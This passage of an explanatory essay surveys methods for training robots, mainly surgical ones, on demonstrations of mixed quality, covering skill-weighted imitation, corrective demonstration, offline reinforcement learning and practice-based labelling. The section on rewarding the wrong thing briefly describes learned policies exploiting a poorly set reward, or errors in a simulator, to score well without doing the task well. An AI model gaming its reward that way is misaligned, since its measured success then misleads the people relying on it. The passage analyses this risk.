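Suppose three surgeons aim at the same spot, and one typically misses by 1 mm and the other two by 3 mm. The plain mean of their aims typically misses by 1.45 mm, which is worse than the best surgeon alone. If the mean weights each surgeon by the inverse square of their typical miss, the weaker two each count a ninth as much as the best, and the weighted mean typically misses by 0.90 mm.

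To avoid compounding error, VILD estimates a reward that the expert seems to be pursuing and trains a simulated body to earn it, rather than copying the intended movements directly. It also samples more often from the demonstrators it currently rates as skilled. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, VILD scored 4,559, while the best rival method scored 1,244. Without this preferential sampling, it scored 1,848. On the more complicated Humanoid task, however, VILD did better without the sampling (4,840 against 3,781), and a rival method scored 4,274.

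Tangkaratt and colleagues also tested VILD with noise that its model does not describe, which varied over time and with the size of the movement, as human unsteadiness does. VILD still scored 4,394 on HalfCheetah. When the noise fit the model, VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, though its noise estimates for the weakest ones were inaccurate. But all ten demonstrators were the same trained program with different amounts of added noise, so they shared one intention, which may not be true of surgeons.

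### Skill that varies with the situation

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, allows a surgeon to be good at one step and poor at another. It gives each situation s a list of numbers f(s), which represents the skills the situation calls for, and each demonstrator i a list ω_i, which represents how much of each skill that person has. The two lists combine into a skill level between 0 and 1:

α_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

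Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. When there are N possible actions, the model of what the person does is

π_i(a | s) = α_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − α_i(s)) / N

where π* is the best policy. This is the noisy expert from Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3, with a separate noise level for each person and situation. Training adjusts the policy and both lists of numbers together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

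The formula determines the expertise weights, so nobody sets them by hand. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and the current policy gives one of them a probability of 5%. A recording of a demonstrator with skill 0.95 taking that action pulls the policy towards it about eight times as strongly as a recording of a demonstrator with skill 0.2, because the weaker demonstrator's surprising choice is more likely to be noise under the model.

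If errors are uniform noise, weighting isn't strictly necessary, because low-temperature sampling would find the best action given unlimited data, as in Proposition 3. Under ILEED's assumptions, weighting therefore mainly reduces the number of recordings needed. It would be essential if weak demonstrators tended to choose the same wrong action, but the formula does not describe that case.

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The advantage was largest where demonstrators were very unequal in skill. In a simulated maze with moving obstacles, where one demonstrator acted almost perfectly and nine acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1 and behavioural cloning scored 0.18.

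ILEED's results on human data are harder to interpret. On the robomimic task of fitting a square nut over a rod, its success rate was 6.7 to 8.0 percentage points higher than cloning's when it learned from two operators of the same grade, and 3.3 to 4.0 points higher when it learned from two grades together. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. The gain should have been largest in the most mixed pool if it came from discounting weak operators. It was smallest there, which suggests that the method mostly helps when data are scarce. However, these figures are averages of three training runs, and some of the differences are within the spread of those runs.

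Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator, without giving the ratings to their algorithm, ILEED. ILEED estimated the groups' skill levels from endgames with only kings and pawns. From weakest to strongest, the estimates were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. The order is right, but the top two groups are almost indistinguishable.

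Both experiments treated each demonstrator's skill as constant across situations, because letting it vary did not improve performance. The evidence for letting skill vary comes from a simulation with three tasks and three demonstrators. When each demonstrator was expert at a different task and acted almost at random on the others, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were expert at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94, so estimating skill slightly reduces performance when the demonstrators are equally skilled.

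### Guessing who made each move

Real mistakes are seldom uniform noise. A surgeon who struggles with knots doesn't move the needle in random directions but ties knots badly in a characteristic way. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, make this objection to ILEED and propose LEOS-IL, in which poor actions can follow any pattern. The model treats the recordings of demonstrator i as a mixture:

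ρ_i(s, a) = α_i ρ*(s, a) + (1 − α_i) ρ_sub(s, a)

Here ρ_i(s, a) is how often the situation s and the action a occur together in demonstrator i's recordings, and ρ* and ρ_sub are how often they occur together under the best policy and under some inferior policy. The algorithm is not given either policy. It assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two and differ only in α_i, the share of their actions that come from the best one.

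Nobody has labelled the actions as good or bad, but the recordings do show who made them, and this provides an indirect clue. Suppose two surgeons supply equal amounts of data, with α at 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If a movement has a probability x of being good, the probability that the first surgeon made it is

P(first surgeon) = 0.1 + 0.8x

A network can learn to estimate the left-hand side by guessing which surgeon made each movement. If its estimate is 74%, then x is 0.8. The estimate of x becomes less precise as the surgeons become more alike. With α at 0.55 and 0.45, the formula becomes 0.45 + 0.1x, and an error of one percentage point in the network's estimate shifts the estimate of x by 0.1.

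This calculation needs the values of α, so LEOS-IL alternates as Dawid and Skene's procedure does:

1. It starts with random values of α between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains the network to guess who made each movement, and converts the guesses into scores for how good the movements are.
3. It counts every movement with a score above 0.5 as good, and sets each person's α to the share of their movements that pass.
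4. It repeats the second and third steps. If all the estimates of α end up nearly equal, it starts again from new random values.

LEOS-IL then uses the scores as a reward to train a simulated body. As the body produces its own movements, LEOS-IL retrains the network and revises which demonstrated movements count as good.

Pan, Lu and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies with six artificial demonstrators. Each demonstrator mixed good movements from a fully trained program with poor ones from an early version of it. The share of good movements ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across demonstrators in one test, and from only 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table shows the final scores. The ideal comparison is a standard imitation method given only the good movements.

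| Simulated body | Share of good movements | LEOS-IL | Best rival on all data | Good movements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1 to 0.9 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.9 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Walker | 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05 to 0.15 | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 to 0.15 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
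| Swimmer | 0.05 to 0.15 | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker | 0.05 to 0.15 | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL came close to the ideal comparison and sometimes exceeded it, but it fell short of the program that supplied the good movements. In the easier test, it reached 90% of that program's score on Ant and 55% on HalfCheetah.

In that test, its estimates of α were almost exact. In the harder test, its estimates ranked the six demonstrators correctly but were too high. On Ant, it estimated shares of 0.05 to 0.15 as 0.15 to 0.25. Only 52% of the Ant movements it first accepted as good were actually good, but practice and rescoring raised that to 98%.

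These tests favour LEOS-IL in two ways. Pan, Lu and colleagues built the data from exactly two policies, as LEOS-IL assumes, while ILEED assumes uniform noise and cannot practise. They also set the share of the pool that LEOS-IL accepts as good during practice to the true share. In the harder Ant test, accepting 20% of the movements instead of the true 10% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Accepting 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer than a high one for an engineer who doesn't know the true share.

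### Keeping all the data and asking for the best

An engineer who has a measure of quality can use it without discarding or down-weighting any demonstrator. The network receives a quality label q with each recording and learns π(a | s, q), the probability of action a given situation s and label q. When using the trained network, the engineer sets q to its highest value.

With unlimited data, this would give the same policy as training on the top-labelled recordings alone. It does better when data are limited, because weak surgeons' recordings still teach the network what tissue looks like and how a needle moves. In the earlier example with 100 recordings from each of three surgeons, a network trained only on the best surgeon's recordings erred 22% of the time, and one trained on all three surgeons' recordings without labels erred 17.3% of the time. A network trained on all the recordings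 with labels would err 8.7% of the time if it learned everything from the weaker surgeons except their errors.

The training data for *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, include poor and failed demonstrations, each labeled with its speed, a human rating of its quality and the points where the robot made mistakes. At run time, the operator asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), the robot attempts the task at a requested quality, and the researchers add its successes to the training data, labeled with the speed and smoothness it achieved. After several rounds, the robot produced successful runs of higher quality than any in the original demonstrations. That gain depends on measuring the results of the robot's own attempts, so it can't be attributed to labels on the demonstrations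 alone.

Chess offers the best test of skill labels because every player has a rating. Maia-2, a neural network, predicts the moves humans would make at a given rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions selected because Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999. The gap is wide partly because of how the positions were selected.

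Simple classifiers, however, could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal signals with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating label. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer to pick the best move, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the label affects how the network uses its knowledge much more than the knowledge itself. This is good evidence that one network can learn from weak and strong players together without losing the strong players' knowledge.

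But asking a model for a high rating doesn't guarantee play at that level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested a rating-conditioned model called Allie against people. Without search, Allie missed its opponents' level by 127 rating points on average, and it did worse the stronger they were. When it searched through possible continuations, the average error fell to 49 points.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that adding a chess engine's calculations barely improved Maia-3's predictions for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1% for fast games by players rated above 3000. The strongest players apparently work out some moves by calculation that a network can't reproduce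 by recognising the position, even when given the player's rating. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of a weak player and an imaginary player rated 5000, so a user could ask for a rating of 4000, but no human game shows what play at that level looks like.

Language models can learn from labels too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text and removed the addresses near the end of training. Models reached the same performance with up to 33% less training, and performed better still when given a suitable address at the time of use. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models always shown the source in training become worse at inferring it from the text, which hurts their performance when a prompt has no label and is too short to reveal its source.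 A surgical robot's operator could avoid this problem by always supplying the label.

A more serious difficulty is getting the right labels. If an engineer had labelled the JIGSAWS suturing recordings by hours of experience, a robot set to imitate the most experienced surgeons would have imitated the group with the lowest average score. Engineers could instead use peer ratings, measures of motion, or estimates of each recording's influence on the robot's success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) estimated this influence and found that keeping only the best-looking demonstrations can lower performance if they teach a brittle strategy.

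### What agreement cannot show

Methods that infer skill from the recordings alone can't tell which demonstrators are the skilled ones. In LEOS-IL's formula, swapping ρ* with ρ_sub and replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the recordings fit both versions equally well. In one version the first surgeon is skilled and the second clumsy, and in the other it is the reverse. More recordings can't settle which version is right. Dawid and Skene's model has the same symmetry when there are two possible answers, and starting from the majority vote resolves it only by assuming that most people are usually right.

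In LEOS-IL, an expert therefore checks a few movements. If most of the expert's verdicts contradict the method's labels, the method reverses all the labels. Pan, Lu and colleagues used five such queries in their main experiments, and one worked about as well. So few queries were enough because the expert only had to identify which group was the good one. The artificial data contained only two policies, and the network had already separated them with over 90% accuracy in most cases.

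A single query helps much less if the majority is right about most things and wrong about one. Suppose eight out of ten surgeons learned the same bad habit, which makes them err in 10% of situations. In the other 90%, they err at random 5% of the time. The remaining two surgeons err at random 5% of the time in all situations. The eight then have a true error rate of 14.5% and the two a rate of 5%. If each situation offers two actions and the algorithm treats the majority's action as correct, the eight appear to err 4.5% of the time and the two 14%. Weighting by these estimates gives the better surgeons less influence than a plain vote would. A query about a routine movement would confirm that the majority is right and leave the habit uncorrected.

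### Surgeons with different sound techniques

All three methods assume that there is one best policy and that a skilled person stays close to it. Tangkaratt and colleagues recognise this limitation and designed VILD for demonstrations that differ in quality, not for equally good ones that differ in behaviour. Demonstrations from a pool of surgeons are likely to differ in both ways.

In the earlier example, seven surgeons pass a small blood vessel 3 mm to the left and three pass it 3 mm to the right, all safely. If each surgeon stays within about 0.3 mm of his or her own route, a simple VILD-style algorithm will favour the majority. It estimates a single intended path and weights each surgeon by distance from it. The estimate starts at the mean, 1.2 mm to the left. The seven are closer to it, so the algorithm gives them more weight and the estimate moves towards them. After a few rounds it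 lies almost exactly 3 mm to the left, and each of the other three surgeons has about a four-hundredth of the weight of each of the seven.

The robot passes the vessel safely, which it did not do with the plain mean, but only because the algorithm has underrated three good surgeons. VILD gives each person one noise level for the whole operation, so these three surgeons' choice of route would also reduce their influence on every other step, including any at which they are the best of the ten.

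ILEED assumes uniform noise, which makes it less likely to treat a minority as unskilled. Suppose each of the ten surgeons always takes the same route, with seven going left and three going the other way. ILEED can explain the recordings in two ways. The first is that all ten are skilled and the best policy goes left 70% of the time, which gives one recording from each surgeon a joint probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.0022. The second is that the best policy always goes left and the other three surgeons act at random, which gives a probability of 1/N³ with N possible movements. With seven or fewer movements, the second explanation fits better, and ILEED would treat the minority as unskilled. With eight or more, the first fits better, because three people acting at random are unlikely to choose the same movement.

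But the calculation would be the same if the route on the right were dangerous. ILEED would then include a shared mistake in its best policy, taking the dangerous route 30% of the time. The recordings show that three surgeons do something different, but not whether it is a technique or a bad habit.

LEOS-IL could also fail because it separates movements by whatever distinguishes one surgeon's from another's. If the surgeons differ more in their choice of route than in skill, the network may separate left from right instead of good from bad. An expert who correctly approves a movement on the left would then lead the algorithm to conclude, wrongly, that movements on the right are bad. If the expert saw and approved a movement on the right instead, the algorithm would wrongly conclude that movements on the left are bad.

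The strips that reinforce staple lines in sleeve gastrectomy are a real example. Most of the top-rated Michigan surgeons used them and none of the bottom-rated did, so the strips would help a network predict who was operating, and it would probably score them as part of good surgery. Yet they were also more common among the surgeons with the most leaks. An expert's opinion of the technique might not settle which association to trust, and an engineer would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the strips.

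## The view that results, not demonstrations, must supply the reliability

Answering the question of the reinforcing strips requires comparing outcomes, which no method of imitation does, weighted or not. On the fourth view, imitation can therefore only be a starting point. Demonstrations make a system competent, but it becomes reliable by training on what happened after each action.

Imitation learning treats a movement that caused a bleed the same as one that didn't. It also teaches little about recovery, especially when the demonstrators are good. Suppose two surgeons each record a decisive step 1,000 times, and one errs 2% of the time and the other 15%. The better surgeon's recordings contain at most 20 recoveries and the other's up to 150. A robot that copies only the better surgeon has few examples of what to do after it makes an error.

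In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a dataset recorded in 52 buildings. They attribute the limited reliability of current policies, which get a T-shirt onto a hanger only about 75% of the time even after training on over 5,000 demonstrations, to data that consist mostly of clean successes. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) go further and write that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Chess models that beat the players they learned from are a counterexample, but they do it through low-temperature sampling, which can't supply a recovery that nobody recorded.

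### Corrective demonstration

One remedy is still imitation, but the expert demonstrates what to do in situations that the learner gets into. Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DAgger, at a conference in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what he or she would have done in each of them.
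4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and return to the second step.

For ordinary cloning, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra cost was T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε the error rate. DAgger's data make it possible to measure ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, and the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, if the expert could put any error right at a cost of 5, as with a dropped needle, the bound on the extra cost is 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning. If some errors ruin the rest of the task, as a torn artery might, u can approach 100 and the bound returns to about 10, so corrections help much less.

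People find it awkward to label thousands of separate moments, so in a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. In Hu and colleagues' version, the person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, and the recording ends there. Moving back undoes some progress, but it is easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, and it lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds 75% of the time and the robot can always get back to the start, it will succeed within three attempts 98.4% of the time.

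This outperformed earlier methods on three real tasks for a two-armed robot, using about a tenth of the data. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt does no damage. If a shirt has an unusually narrow collar, the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

Corrections also have limits that collecting more of them won't fix. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. A correction is still a demonstration, and DAgger doesn't check the result. If the supervising surgeon has the same bad habit as the pool of demonstrators, the corrections will reinforce it.

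### Combining two surgeons' better halves

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a reward, such as 1 for an operation without complications and 0 for any other. Offline reinforcement learning does this using only existing recordings and their results. It can combine the best parts of different people's work, even if no single recording contains all of them.

Suppose surgeons A and B each record 100 operations. In the first half of each operation, the surgeon exposes the damaged tissue and gets either a clear or an obstructed view of it. In the second half, the surgeon repairs the damage.

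| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| First half ends with a clear view | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Repair succeeds after a clear view | 45 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| Repair succeeds after an obstructed view | 2 of 10 | 10 of 50 |
| Whole operation succeeds | 47 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

A copy of the pool succeeds in 51% of operations, the surgeons' average. Training only on the successful operations raises this to just 54%. The copy then uses surgeon A's opening 46% of the time and, after a clear view, uses each surgeon's repair equally often.

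Offline reinforcement learning works backwards from the results. After a clear view, B's repair succeeds 90% of the time and A's 50%, so a clear view is worth 0.9 to a system that repairs as B does. An obstructed view is worth 0.2 whoever does the repair. The two openings are therefore worth

A's opening: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

B's opening: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The system opens like A, repairs like B, and succeeds 83% of the time. An engineer who ranked the surgeons by overall results would have chosen B's opening, because B's operations succeed more often.

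The 83% is a prediction about an operation nobody has performed. It assumes the recordings contain everything that affects the result. If A gets a clear view by stretching the tissue, and B's stitches tear stretched tissue, combining their techniques could give worse results than either surgeon gets. Differences between patients can also distort the system's predictions. If the best surgeons receive the hardest tumours, as may have happened in the study of robotic kidney surgery, a system without data on difficulty might attribute the worse results to their techniques.

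Estimated success rates are also unreliable for rare actions. If an unusual movement appears in only one recording and the patient did well, its estimated success rate is 100%. Conservative methods therefore subtract a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger for actions with fewer recordings.

### When recorded results beat cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches for tasks in which the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound how far each falls short of the best policy:

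cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

|S| is the number of possible situations, H the length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. C* measures how well the data cover what the best policy would do. It is 1 if all the data come from the best policy, and at most 3 if a third of them do.

With 100 situations, a task of 50 steps and a million recorded steps, all from the best policy, the bound is 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline reinforcement learning. If C* is 3, the bound for offline reinforcement learning rises only to 0.14, but the bound for cloning exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. More data would not fix this, because the first term of the cloning bound doesn't contain N. By Proposition 1, copies of a mixed pool have the same weakness.

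Kumar and colleagues prove that, given data from a flawless expert, no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. They expect recorded results to help even with expert or near-expert data if the robot will start from different situations than the expert did, or if only a few steps are critical. For example, a robot reaching for an object can take many routes, and only the grasp has to be exact. Recorded results let the robot learn quickly that most routes are good enough, while cloning tries to reproduce the expert's choice among them. This advantage disappears if a mistake at any step causes the task to fail.

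Their most surprising finding is that, on long tasks, a clumsy demonstrator's recordings with results can be more useful than the same number of expert recordings without results. This requires that the clumsy recordings, despite their mistakes, still cover what the best policy would do. The bound for offline reinforcement learning can then grow with √H, while the bound for cloning an expert grows with H. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot tasks, where the experts were hand-written programs and the noisy data included their failed attempts.

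| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The results with human demonstrators were much weaker. On simulated tasks for a robot hand, offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at handling a pen. Without careful tuning, it was often no better than cloning, even on the programs' data. Kumar and colleagues list the robomimic study among those that found cloning better. The theory gives good reasons to use results with a mixed pool, but there is only weak evidence that this works on human recordings alone.

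### Labelling actions by whether they helped

The strongest results come from robots that also practise. Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and their method, RECAP, starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
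2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The policy trains on all the data so far, with a label on each action that tells it whether the action improved the outlook.

The label depends on the advantage of the action, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the predicted value afterwards, minus the predicted value before. Each step costs 1. Suppose a robot is about to pick up the metal filter holder of an espresso machine, and the value function predicts 60 more steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 45 more if the grip is good and 90 more if the grip is crooked:

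good grip: −10 − 45 + 60 = +5

crooked grip: −10 − 90 + 60 = −40

The robot won't fail until it tries to insert the holder, but the bad label goes to the grip that caused the failure. An action gets the label "positive" when its advantage is above a threshold, and human corrections always get that label. After training, the operator asks the policy for positive actions only. These labels work like the quality labels in the previous section, except that they come from results and apply to single actions.

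The method would also find the best combination in the two-surgeon example. The pool's success rate is 51% overall and 64% after a clear view. A's opening raises the expected rate to 60% and B's lowers it to 42%, so only A's opening is labelled positive. After a clear view, only B's repair is labelled positive. One round of labelling is enough here because A's openings and B's repairs are both common in the data. Kumar and colleagues show that a single round can fall well short when good actions are rare, which is a reason to repeat the process with new attempts.

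Amin and colleagues compared the final robots with versions trained on demonstrations of the task but not on practice. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput, the number of successes per hour, and cut the failure rate by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, and throughput fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

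The starting success rate for espresso is unclear. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports that the rate more than doubled, so it must have been below 50%. If failures only halved, as in the paper, it was about 80% or higher. The improvement was large in either case.

In another test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is the clearest evidence for the fourth view, because the robot removed a specific fault by practice alone. The method of learning from results also matters, since two other reinforcement learning methods used the same data on T-shirts and shorts and hardly improved on the robot that had not practised.

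None of these tests compared the robots' failure rates with those of the people who trained them. The same company later compared a robot with people, but only on speed, using a method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its movements during the most delicate part of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues report in *RL Token* that this raised the success rate for inserting a screw from 20% to 65%. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), practice cut the robot's median for plugging in a network cable from 228 control steps to 66, while people operating it remotely took 146. Half of the robot's attempts after practice were faster than any demonstration. It needed only 15 minutes of recorded practice, or two hours including time spent resetting the task.

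A robot that has learned by practice can then contribute to a pool of training data, and may be the best demonstrator in it. The training data for *π0.7* include attempts by the robots that learned through RECAP. This single general model matched those specialists on their own tasks and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Versions trained without the robots' own attempts, or without labels for speed and quality, did worse.

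### Rare failures and real patients

The robot with the T-shirt failed often at first, so it had plenty of failures to learn from. Serious injuries in surgery are much rarer. If a robot causes one in every 1,000 operations, there is a 55% chance that 600 operations will include none. This rarity also makes it hard to judge surgeons by their results. Robots have an advantage because every copy can learn from the others. If 100 copies each did 240 operations a year, about as many as a top-rated Michigan surgeon, they would produce 24,000 results. But only about 24 of those would be serious injuries, and some would have more to do with the patient or the hospital than with the robot's movements.

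The robots also learned by failing, which is acceptable with shirts and cardboard but not with patients. Offline reinforcement learning avoids deliberate experiments by using operations that surgeons have already done, but the first patient to receive A's opening and B's repair is still a test of the combination. An engineer can reduce the risk by having the robot practise on artificial tissue, with a surgeon ready to take over, and by keeping its movements close to those of its demonstrators. Xu and colleagues do the latter by penalising movements that depart from the original model's suggestion. But a robot kept closer to its demonstrators can discover less that they did not already know.

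### Rewarding the wrong thing

A system trained on results will optimize whatever the engineer measures. RECAP gives a penalty of 1 for each step and a large fixed penalty for a failure. Suppose the failure penalty is 1,000, and a quicker way of passing a needle saves 20 steps but raises the risk of failure by one percentage point. The extra risk adds 10 to the average penalty while the saved steps remove 20, so the method would label the dangerous shortcut as an improvement. The engineer would have to set the failure penalty above 2,000 to prevent this.

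Omissions are harder to notice. Among the Michigan sleeve surgeons, complication rates were almost unrelated to how much weight patients lost. A robot rewarded only for avoiding complications might leave too much of the stomach in place, which could be safer in the first month but useless after a year. A learned measure has similar weaknesses. Pan and colleagues, who use the scores from LEOS-IL as a reward, warn that a policy can maximize those scores by sticking to a few high-scoring actions without recovering the best behaviour as a whole.

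Surgeons pursue many aims that no one has written down, and a robot that stays close to their movements will tend to serve those aims too. This is a reason to combine imitation with learning from results, even when results are plentiful.

### Simulators and near misses

In a simulator, failures harm nobody, and engineers can repeat a rare emergency thousands of times. Simulated data can also cover situations that demonstrators avoid. Kumar and colleagues mention a self-driving project that shifted the car's position to create examples of drifting off course.

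The simulator must accurately model whatever causes the failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that policies can exploit errors in learned simulators to earn rewards they wouldn't get in reality, and concludes that simulators cannot replace physical measurements of results. A robot that practises on simulated tissue that never tears may learn to pull too hard. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of its own system, shows that a gap between simulation and reality can remain even in factory work. The company's simulated robots reach 100% success, but its real ones are still improving. Practice on real robots raised throughput by 42% when moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor.

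A robot can learn from near misses in real operations. For every needle that tears a vessel, there may be 30 that pass too close, and if both have the same cause, the robot has 30 times as many examples to learn from. A value function can find such moments even in operations that end well. In one successful laundry run that Amin and colleagues show, the predicted value drops at the robot's mistakes and rises as it recovers. Each action needs its own label, because the mistake should get a bad label and the recovery a good one. The monitoring system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also detects impending failures, using inconsistencies in a robot's behaviour, and needs no examples of failure for training.

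Near misses don't help with failures that give no warning. A join in the bowel may look sound throughout the operation and leak days later, and a vessel hidden behind scar tissue may tear without an earlier near miss. Near misses can also mislead if they are common in skilled work, since good surgeons often have to operate close to vessels. An engineer can only find out which near misses predict injuries by comparing them with injuries that occurred, which again takes a very large number of operations.

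## Whether demonstrators' mistakes are random or shared

Learning from results takes many operations and causes some injuries. An engineer could avoid much of it if the demonstrators' mistakes were random, because a vote removes random errors but not shared ones. The disagreement over whether a pool of demonstrators can beat its best member is therefore mainly about which kind of error is more common. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that beat the players they learned from, which is evidence of random error in chess. Abreu and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions are widespread elsewhere.

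### A rare variant

Take again the three surgeons who err 2%, 15% and 15% of the time at a decisive step, and suppose that a few patients have an unusual arrangement of vessels there. The best surgeon recognises the variant and still acts correctly 98% of the time. The other two usually treat it as ordinary anatomy and act correctly only 20% of the time. If each surgeon supplies a third of the recordings, the right action's share in these patients is

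(0.98 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.46

If there is only one wrong action, demonstrators choose it for these patients 54% of the time, so a copy that always takes the most common choice is always wrong. A copy that samples its actions errs on 54% of these patients at a temperature of 1, 58% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.1.

Let v be the proportion of patients with the variant. If errors on all other patients are random, the copy makes none there, and the two error rates are

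copy: v × 1 + (1 − v) × 0 = v

best surgeon: v × 0.02 + (1 − v) × 0.02 = 0.02

The copy therefore fails fewer patients than the best surgeon only while fewer than 2% of patients have the variant. If 1% have it, the copy fails 100 patients in 10,000 and the best surgeon fails 200. But the copy fails all 100 patients who have the variant, and the best surgeon would fail only two of them.

When more than 2% of patients have the variant, voting is still better than copying everyone in proportion. If 5% have it, the low-temperature copy errs 5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a copy at temperature 1 and 18.3% for each of the weaker surgeons.

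The copy's failure also depends on the weaker surgeons making the same mistake. If their errors were split evenly between two wrong actions, each would have 27%, and the right action would win with 46%. A wrong action would win only if it accounted for more than 85% of the mistakes. The right action would also win, with over half the total, if the best surgeon's recordings counted slightly more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others'. But the engineer would have to know who the best surgeon was, and can't tell that from the recordings alone.

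### Votes among single judgments

Most medical research on pooling concerns panels of doctors who each judge a case once, whereas the copy learns from many recordings of each surgeon. With the same three error rates and independent errors, a majority is wrong if both weaker surgeons err, or if the best surgeon and exactly one of the others err:

0.15² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.0225 + 0.0051 = 0.028

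The vote's error rate is the 2.8% given earlier, which is worse than the best surgeon's 2%. When the two colleagues each err 15% of the time, a vote improves on the best surgeon only if that surgeon errs more than 3.0% of the time. On patients with the variant, the panel errs 65% of the time and the copy errs every time, because only the panel sometimes gets the right answer by luck.

*When the crowd gets it wrong* traces the mathematics of majority voting to Condorcet, who in 1785 considered voters of equal competence choosing between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority's error rate falls toward zero as the number of voters grows.

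Correlation limits this gain. Let e be each voter's error rate, n the number of voters, and ρ the correlation between any two voters' errors. The proportion of voters who are wrong then varies from case to case with a variance of

e(1 − e) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks to nothing as n grows. Comparing this with the variance for independent voters gives the number of independent voters that the panel is worth:

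n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between voters' errors, ρ, is 0.1, ten voters are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 9.2. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or ten, independent voters.

The formula gives the amount by which the vote fluctuates, but not whether it settles on the right answer. Suppose each voter errs on 15% of cases overall, but on 60% of the hardest tenth and 10% of the rest. The correlation between voters' errors is then 0.18. The table compares the majority's error rate with that of a panel of equally accurate voters whose errors are independent.

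| Voters | Independent errors | Hard and easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 7.3% |
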